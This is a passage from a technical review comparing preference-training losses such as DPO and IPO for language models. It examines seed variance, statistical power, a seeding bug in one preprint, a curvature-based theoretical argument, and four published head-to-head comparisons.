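The scores may not follow a normal distribution either. The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41 per cent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the others, so it looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. If one run in three fails this way, a set of three runs will contain no failure 30 per cent of the time. The same seeds hardly affected the language of the model's reasoning, which was Greek in all three runs, so each measure needs its own estimate of seed variance.

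That experiment used supervised training. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a small example from preference training in *CaveBench*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to work out from images which controls someone had applied to a physical apparatus, using supervised training followed by DPO, SimPO or KTO. Two KTO runs scored 35.0 and 41.5 per cent on questions with four events, and both scored 14.5 per cent on questions with six.

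The test had 200 questions of each of these lengths, so the 6.5-point gap is 13 questions. If two equally able models disagreed on 40 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of √40 = 6.3 questions. The gap is about twice that, so it may be partly due to the small test. DPO and SimPO were only 1.3 points apart on the questions with six events. With two seeds and 200 questions, that gap is almost no evidence about which is better.

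*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports seeds for DPO and IPO together. Its experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with LoRA, a beta of 0.1 and an IPO target margin of 5, and recorded the margins after 1,000 steps.

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO margin | 785 | 2,219 | 152 | 348 |
| IPO margin | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 7.1 |

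The smallest DPO margin is 152, where the logistic loss on a pair is 0.00000025. The loss is almost flat there, so it has little effect on the final margin, and DPO's margins differ by a factor of 14 across runs. IPO's margins stay much closer together because its loss pulls them towards a target. The paper attributes DPO's spread to data order, but with LoRA the seed usually sets the starting weights too.

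This does not mean that DPO's answers vary 14 times as much in quality. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, and all eight margins are positive. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), political agreement scores for three base models varied less between seeds with DPO than with supervised training. A developer cannot safely use the spread of one method or measure to estimate the spread of another.

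### A comparison of 20 DPO variants

In a single-author preprint from March 2026, Li ran 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each, for 100 runs. Every run started from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Instruct and used pairs of the model's own answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Li measured exact-match accuracy on 1,319 other GSM8K problems, where the starting model scored 31.2 per cent. The table shows nine of the variants.

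| Variant | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over 5 seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.60 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.80 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | 1.45 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.75 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.11 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.9% | 2.43 | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.27 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.13 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
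| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.12 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two losses were equally good. Li calculated it with Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups and allows the groups to have different spreads.

With 19 comparisons against DPO, one or more low p-values are likely to appear by chance. If no variant truly differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.05/19 = 0.0026. Only SimPO has a p-value below this threshold, and it did worse than DPO, so no variant did significantly better.

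The study also shows that a loss value is a poor guide to how well a model performs. SPPO finished with a loss of 84, which Li describes as divergence, but still had the third-highest accuracy of the 20. CalDPO finished with losses between 10 and 45 and scored 52.2 per cent.

### What could five seeds detect?

Li concludes that changing the loss function makes a difference of about 1 point and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO. This conclusion relies partly on a claim that five seeds give 80 per cent power to detect a 1-point difference, which Li equates with 0.8 standard deviations. But DPO's standard deviation in the table is 2.27, so 1 point is only 0.44 standard deviations. Even detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations with 80 per cent power would take about 26 runs per variant. The next table gives the power of five runs per variant when both variants have DPO's standard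 deviation, which is close to the median for all 20 variants.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference detected with 80% power | 4.6 points | 7.8 points |
| Power to detect 1 point | about 10% | below 1% |

Detecting a 1-point difference with 80 per cent power would have taken about 80 runs per variant, even without the correction. A variant that was truly 4 points better than DPO would usually have failed the corrected test.

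A non-significant result is therefore not evidence that two losses are equal. The 95 per cent interval for IPO's advantage over DPO runs from −0.2 to 5.4 points, so the data are consistent with no advantage or a large one. Even the hinge loss, which averaged almost the same as DPO, could be more than 3 points better or worse. To show that two losses are practically equal, a researcher would first have to define a negligible difference, perhaps 1 point, and then show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. None of the 19 comparisons comes close to meeting this standard.

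A researcher who had planned to compare only IPO with DPO would not need to correct for 19 tests. IPO's p-value of 0.061 would still narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold, but a result that close justifies running more seeds rather than dropping the question.

The table also contains evidence that the choice of variant does matter. If the 18 variants other than SimPO and AlphaPO were equally good, their five-run averages should have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, but it is 2.4. An analysis of variance on the published averages and spreads gives F = 5.1, and chance alone would produce a value above about 2.3 in only one in a hundred such studies. DPO's average is near the middle of the range, which makes it hard for any variant to differ significantly from it. This calculation assumes that the published spreads are accurate, which there is reason to doubt.

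### When different seeds give the same run

After the experiments, Li discovered that changing the seed had not changed the data order. Li's program used PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the data and divides it among the processors when training uses more than one. The sampler has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and Li's program never passed it the run's seed. Li calls this a bug in the sampler, but according to the appendix, the cause was that omission in Li's program.

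At this model size, the runs updated all the original weights and added no random ones, so nothing else depended on the seed either. In the study's main comparison, DPO scored exactly 51.18 per cent with three different seeds. Such copies provide no information about seed variance, just like a single run, though they look like perfect stability. In a t-test, their estimated spread would be zero, so even the smallest difference between two losses would appear certain.

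The fault makes the 100-run table hard to interpret. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants had byte-identical final losses across all five seeds. If the five trained models in each of those variants were also identical, their accuracies should have matched, because the test always took the model's most probable next token. Yet no variant in the table has a standard deviation below 0.60. The paper does not explain this. The variation might come from small numerical differences during testing, or the table might mix runs from different versions of the program. In either case, the published standard deviations may not measure how much a new data order changes accuracy.

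All 20 variants may also have used the same data order for most of their runs. If so, the differences between their averages could partly reflect how well each variant suited that order.

Li corrected the program and reran five training methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with three working seeds each. SFT is supervised training on correct solutions.

| | Before the correction | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | New mean |
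|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 38.67 |

The order of the methods stayed the same, which Li takes as confirmation that the loss function has limited impact. But IPO beat DPO on every seed, by 2.96, 2.73 and 3.79 points. Because the runs share seeds, we can use a paired t-test, which gives IPO an average advantage of 3.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.8 to 4.5 and a p-value of about 0.01. These reruns are better evidence on DPO and IPO than the 100-run table because each seed gave a different data order.

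The result still rests on only three seeds, one small model and one set of 1,319 problems, and both losses used an untuned setting of 0.1. The advantage also did not extend beyond the trained task. On the average of three general benchmarks, measured before the correction, IPO scored 59.26 per cent, DPO 59.24 and the untrained model 59.30.

Li also calls IPO the most stable method, with a standard deviation of 0.22 in the reruns against 0.61 for DPO. Both figures come from a formula that divides by the number of runs, which understates the spread in small samples. The usual formula divides by one less than the number of runs and gives 0.27 and 0.75. With three runs each, the standard deviations of two equally stable methods would differ by at least this ratio about a quarter of the time. The 100-run table points the same way, so IPO may well vary less between seeds, but neither set of runs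 is enough to establish this.

The larger models provide less evidence. At 3 billion parameters, Li infers from two scores, 16.45 and 12.43 per cent, that DPO is unstable. The first matches the score from before the correction, so it may come from the old run. At 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 83.85 and IPO 81.35, which reverses their order at the smaller size. Li did not repeat those runs after the correction, so the reversal rests in effect on one run per loss. Sampling error alone gives the 2.5-point gap a standard error of about 1.5 points, if the errors are independent.

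### SimPO's unusual setting

The one significant result in the 100-run table may be due more to a hyperparameter than to the loss. Li says each variant used its published default settings, but the listed beta for SimPO is 0.1. *SimPO* recommends searching between 2.0 and 2.5, and *GAW-PO* (2026), a more recent comparison, used 10.

Li set SimPO's fixed margin, gamma, to 0.5. The implied preference probability passes 50 per cent only when the difference in average log-probability per token exceeds gamma/beta. With Li's settings, gamma/beta is 5, so the preferred answer's tokens would have to be about 148 times as probable, on average, as the rejected answer's. The ranges in *SimPO* put gamma/beta between 0.12 and 0.8, and *GAW-PO* used 0.3.

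The unusual beta cannot be the whole explanation, because SimPO had the highest score of all methods at 7 billion parameters with the same listed settings. But the result at 1.5 billion parameters is evidence only against SimPO with a beta of 0.1. More seeds would not have changed this, because they would only have measured performance at that setting more precisely.

### What would enough runs cost?

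Before training with many seeds, a developer can check that changing the seed affects training by running two seeds for a few steps and comparing the logged losses. The loss at the first step is the same for every seed, so the comparison has to use later steps. If those losses match to the last digit, the code is probably not passing the seed to the sampler.

In Li's timings at 1.5 billion parameters, a DPO run took 20 minutes and an IPO run took 26 minutes on one H100 processor. Sixteen runs of each would take about 12 hours and cost about $37 at Li's price of $3 an hour. At 7 billion parameters, the same 32 runs would take about 185 hours and cost about $560. Testing the models would add to these figures.

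For much larger models, 16 runs per loss may not be feasible. With three runs per loss and a seed standard deviation of 2 points, a comparison has 80 per cent power only if the true difference is about 6 points or more. A paper that reports three runs should state that limit next to its result.

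## What have direct comparisons of the losses found?

Four research teams have trained models with both losses, tried several settings of each, and judged the models by their outputs. Two teams found little difference. A third found the squared loss clearly better, and a fourth found that the two did equally well on one task but DPO's logistic loss did much better on another.

### Similar results after separate tuning

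In the earliest of these comparisons, a 2024 summarisation experiment by Tang and colleagues, six losses had similar curves of win rate against drift. Drift hardly depended on the loss when beta was small, but when beta was large, the squared loss kept the model closer to the reference model than the logistic loss did, with the hinge loss in between.

Tang and colleagues also had PaLM 2, a Google language model, compare the trained models' summaries with a fixed opponent's on 2,000 examples. The losses performed about equally well, and the choice of beta mattered more than the choice of loss. They don't give the number of seeds in the main text. Because they pooled checkpoints from many betas and training times, their results show how good a model each loss can produce, but not how hard that model is to find.

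In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned the losses more thoroughly, on larger and newer models. A version appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They used the same two stages for eight methods, supervised training followed by preference training. For each of DPO and IPO, they tried six or seven values of beta or tau, some as low as 0.001, and three or four learning rates. The table shows the best settings and scores for four of their six set-ups.

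| Model and task | Best beta, DPO | Best tau, IPO (target margin) | Yardstick | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 0.005 (100) | Win rate, 500 posts | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.003 | 0.001 (500) | ArenaHard win rate | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.05 (10) | Average of six tests | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.005 (100) | Average of six tests | 32.8% | 32.3% |

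The largest gap is half a point. In another set-up, with Mistral 7B, IPO scored highest of the eight methods on the version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for answer length.

Gorbatovski and colleagues appear to have trained one model per setting. The four seeds behind their mathematics scores probably changed only how the finished models sampled answers. They also seem to have chosen settings using the benchmarks they report, which makes the scores somewhat too high, but DPO and IPO should have gained about equally because they had similar numbers of trials. One tie between two single runs would be weak evidence, but four near-ties on different models and tasks are more convincing, because gaps this small would rarely occur four times if scores varied by several points between training seeds.

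The tuned constants agree fairly well with the earlier calculation that tau should be a tenth to a quarter of beta. The best tau was in that range in four of the six set-ups, and in the other two it was a third of beta in one and half of beta in the other. Every best tau was below TRL's default of 0.1. IPO's best learning rate was lower than DPO's in only one set-up and higher in two, so these searches do not support a general rule that IPO needs lower rates.

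### What did separate the methods?

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the important divide is between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's or IPO's, depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score separately. On ArenaHard, the four pairwise methods trained on Llama 8B scored between 19.0 and 21.5 per cent, and the four pointwise methods scored between 13.5 and 17.3 per cent.

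If eight methods are divided at random into two labelled groups of four, the chance that the first group contains the four highest scores is 1 in 70, which gives a p-value of 0.014. The 3-billion-parameter models gave mixed results, and at 7 billion parameters the two groups did about equally well on mathematics.

The proposed explanation is that some prompts raise or lower the scores of all their answers. If both answers' scores rise by 2, a pairwise loss stays the same but a pointwise loss changes. A model trained with a pointwise loss may therefore use some of its capacity to remove such shifts, leaving less for the pairs it still orders wrongly. Gorbatovski and colleagues report evidence for this from networks with one to eight hidden units, trained with 1,000 seeds per configuration.

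DPO and IPO are on the same side of this divide, so the explanation gives no reason to expect a gap between them, but it also does not justify treating all pairwise methods as equal. According to the paper's introduction, tuned methods perform similarly to DPO or worse, but SimPO scored 21.5 per cent on ArenaHard, compared with 19.0 for DPO. The intervals around the two scores overlap, so SimPO's lead could be noise.

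### The curvature argument

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, give a theoretical reason to prefer the squared loss, based on curvature, the rate at which a loss curve's slope changes. If the loss is strongly curved around its lowest point, any margin with a nearly minimal loss must be close to the best margin, whereas if the curve is almost flat there, many different margins give nearly the same loss.

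Let h* be the best margin for a pair, ε the amount by which a model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible, and c the smallest curvature over the relevant range of margins. Then

$$\text{average of } (h-h^*)^2 \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{c}$$

The squared loss has a curvature of 2 at every margin $h$. The curvature of the logistic loss is $\beta^2\sigma(\beta h)(1-\sigma(\beta h))$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this falls from 0.0025 at $h = 0$ to about 0.000066 at $h = 50$ and 0.00000045 at $h = 100$.

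The difference between 2 and 0.0025 comes only from the units and cancels in the ratio ε/c, but no constant can remove the decline along the logistic curve. If all labels agree and training has reduced each loss on a pair to 1 per cent of its starting value, the squared loss with a target of 5 requires a margin h between 4.5 and 5.5. The logistic loss requires only that h be at least about 50, so a margin of 500 would also meet the requirement.

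The next step goes from the answers in the data to the answers that the best model would write. This requires coverage, meaning that the data must include those answers often enough. If the best model writes no answer more than C times as often as the source of the data does, errors in the scores grow by a factor of at most C. (Agarwal and colleagues use a weaker condition, but this one is sufficient.)

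Finally, they convert the errors in the scores into a distance between the best model, π*, and the trained model, π:

$$\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^R}{2}\cdot\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}$$

Here R is the largest absolute margin that the theory allows. For example, if R is 4, C is 2 and ε/c is 0.01, the KL divergence is at most 0.79. If only the curvature changes and is a hundred times lower, the limit rises to 57. Large margins therefore weaken the guarantee under the logistic loss in two ways, by reducing c and by increasing the factor e^R.

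How much the logistic loss's flat tail matters depends on the labels. At the DPO optimum, σ(βh) equals p, the share of people who prefer the first answer, so the loss's curvature is β²p(1−p). This is 36 per cent of its maximum when p is 0.9, 4 per cent when p is 0.99 and 0.4 per cent when p is 0.999, so the loss is nearly flat at its optimum only when almost everyone agrees. With more disagreement, the flat tail matters mainly if training pushes the margins past the optimum, which can happen when each pair has a single label and the model memorises it.

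Each loss has a different best model π*, so a tighter limit for IPO means only that the trained model is close to IPO's optimum, not that people would prefer its answers. The theory also assumes that the chosen class of models contains this optimum. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the preference model behind the squared loss is less realistic than Bradley-Terry. Under that model, the probability of a preference rises linearly with the gap in scores, so a large enough gap would give a probability above 1.

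### A summarisation run in which DPO collapsed

Agarwal and colleagues tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, in what they call "a small empirical study" in the conference version's abstract. They trained T5 Large, which has 770 million parameters, for 20,000 steps with each loss at betas of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, using a single base learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a small KL penalty. At regular intervals, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the trained model's summaries with those of the starting model. They don't report how many training seeds they used.

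At first, both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate. The logistic loss reached its best result after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared loss stayed near its peak for the rest of the run. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers fell under both losses, but much more sharply under the logistic loss. With the squared loss, measuring margins against the reference model gave consistently better results than leaving the reference model out.

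At the end of training, the average size of the margins was about 73 under DPO and 4.7 under IPO. Agarwal and colleagues list curvatures of 0.00066 and 2.0 at those margins, which match the formulas for curvature with respect to beta × h. With respect to h itself, the values would be 0.0000066 and 0.5 at the betas they report. With either choice of variable, DPO's curvature had fallen to about 0.3 per cent of its value at h = 0, while IPO's had not changed.

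These measurements are consistent with the argument, but they do not show that low curvature caused the collapse. With R at 73, the factor e^R exceeds 10³¹, so the theorem's bound is too loose to distinguish a good DPO model from a bad one. The squared loss also stops widening margins once they reach its target, which could have prevented the collapse regardless of the curvature.

The optimiser may have contributed too. Agarwal and colleagues used Adafactor, which divides gradients by their recent size much as Adam does. At a margin of 73, the logistic coefficient is about 0.1 per cent of its starting value, but once Adafactor has adjusted to such small gradients, its steps need not be small.

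The run was also long, at 20,000 steps of 32 pairs each, or 640,000 pairs. If the dataset had its usual 92,000 or so training pairs, the run made about seven passes through it, and DPO peaked during the first. Developers often train for only one pass. The experiment is therefore good evidence that IPO tolerates long training better than DPO in this set-up, but weaker evidence about the best checkpoint each loss can produce.

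The tuning also leaves some doubt, because DPO did best at a beta of 0.1, the lowest value in the grid, and an even lower one might have been better. But the grid also included a logistic beta of 1.0, which gives roughly the same optimal margins as the squared loss at the reported beta of 0.5, so the result can't simply be due to weak regularisation in every DPO run.

### A task on which DPO was far ahead

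In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, all on Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they planned a grid of three learning rates, three weights on a KL penalty and up to three values of a constant specific to the method. They picked the best runs by reward and by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared their answers with the starting model's on 200 prompts, and the 2-billion-parameter reward model gave a second set of win rates.

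| | Reddit summaries, 2B judge | Reddit summaries, 7B judge | Helpful and harmless dialogue, 2B judge | Helpful and harmless dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62% | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 69% | 48% | 51% |

The paper's abstract lists both methods among the consistent top performers. That description is fair for summaries, but on dialogue IPO did no better than the starting model and ranked 13th of the 18 methods in the results table. With 200 prompts, the 18-point gap under the larger judge is about 3.7 standard errors even if the two sets of errors are independent, so the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain it.

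Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70 per cent. If its errors are random, they limit any win rate to about 70 per cent. The tie between DPO and IPO at 69 per cent on summaries would then be close to that limit, and a real difference between them would hardly show. The gap on dialogue would be even larger without these errors.

But the two methods differed in more than the loss. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, and do not say that they did the same for IPO. Earlier experiments showed that training on the model's own new answers can improve results even when the loss function stays the same. Online training could therefore explain much of DPO's lead, but not why the lead appeared on only one task.

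The constants are also hard to interpret because both grids include zero, and IPO's best setting on dialogue used that value. In the usual formulas, a beta of zero would make the logistic loss the same for every model, and a tau of zero would put IPO's target at infinity. Spangher and colleagues describe these constants as weights for staying close to the starting model, so they are probably not the beta and tau of those formulas.

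Their paper lists the best settings but doesn't show how the ranking of DPO and IPO changes across the grid. DPO's best learning rate on both tasks was 10⁻⁷, the lowest value tested. IPO's was 10⁻⁷ for summaries and 10⁻⁶ for dialogue, so a developer who tuned IPO on one task and reused the setting on the other would have missed its best result. The stated grids account for at most 1,377 of the 3,500 runs. Some of the others may have been repeats, but the paper doesn't report seeds or the spread across runs.

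### Why do the results disagree?

| | Task and model | Tuning of each loss | Training seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Summaries | Several betas, two learning rates | Not given in main text | About equal |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Summaries, T5 770M | Three betas, one learning rate | Not given | IPO better, DPO collapses |
| Spangher and colleagues | Summaries and dialogue, Gemma 2B | Up to 27 settings | Not given | Equal on summaries under the larger judge, DPO 18 points ahead on dialogue |
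| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Summaries, chat and mathematics, 3B to 14B | At least 18 settings | Apparently one per setting | Gaps of half a point or less in the four set-ups above |

The task alone cannot explain why the results differ, because all four teams trained on Reddit summaries and only Agarwal and colleagues found a clear winner there. Gorbatovski and colleagues used much shorter runs, with one pass of about 570 steps through their summaries, and learning rates around a hundredth as high as those of Agarwal and colleagues. Tang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, as Agarwal and colleagues did, but at lower learning rates. They compared peak results across checkpoints from the whole run, which a collapse late in training would not have lowered.

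The tuned constants can also make the two losses almost identical. The next table gives each loss's coefficient, the factor that scales a pair's gradient, as a percentage of its starting value. The first two percentage columns use the best settings Gorbatovski and colleagues found for Llama 8B, and the last two use the settings Agarwal and colleagues report.

| h | DPO, beta 0.003 | IPO, target 500 | DPO, beta 0.1 | IPO, target 2 |
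|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| 20 | 97% | 96% | 24% | −900% |
| 100 | 85% | 80% | 0.01% | −4,900% |

At the Llama settings, DPO and IPO weight pairs in nearly the same way as long as the margins stay below about 100. Adam cancels most of the remaining difference in scale, so the two runs should produce similar models. Gradient clipping, which Gorbatovski and colleagues set at a norm of 2, probably affected IPO much more often than DPO. At the other pair of settings, IPO already reduces margins that DPO still increases. The losses may therefore hardly differ after tuning partly because tuning selects constants that give them similar curves.

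Evaluation methods account for smaller differences. The judge's instructions in the T5 experiment specified "very short and high quality summaries", so a model could lose simply because its summaries grew longer. On the Llama summaries, seven of the eight methods won more than 90 per cent of comparisons, which left little room for differences among those seven. Coding errors can matter as much as the choice of judge, as Hugging Face's corrected IPO results showed.

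Model size does not obviously explain the disagreement. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO and IPO performed similarly at every size they tested, up to 14 billion parameters. Noise may explain some of the smaller gaps, but none of the four teams reports how much the difference between DPO and IPO varies across training seeds.

For a developer who tunes each loss, trains for about one pass and chooses checkpoints by win rate, these studies give little reason to expect a gain from changing the loss. The case for IPO is stronger when training is long, labels are nearly unanimous or nobody checks intermediate models. IPO's slower decline in the 2024 over-optimisation study fits this pattern. Its 3.2-point lead in Li's corrected reruns, where both losses used an untuned constant of 0.1, fits less closely. Curvature may partly explain IPO's advantage, but a finite target margin predicts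 the same advantage. The truncated quadratic loss could help separate the two explanations, because it has the same curvature below the target but does not push margins above the target back down. Tang and colleagues found that it reached a similar peak win rate to the squared loss at about the same beta, but they did not test whether it performs as well under long training.
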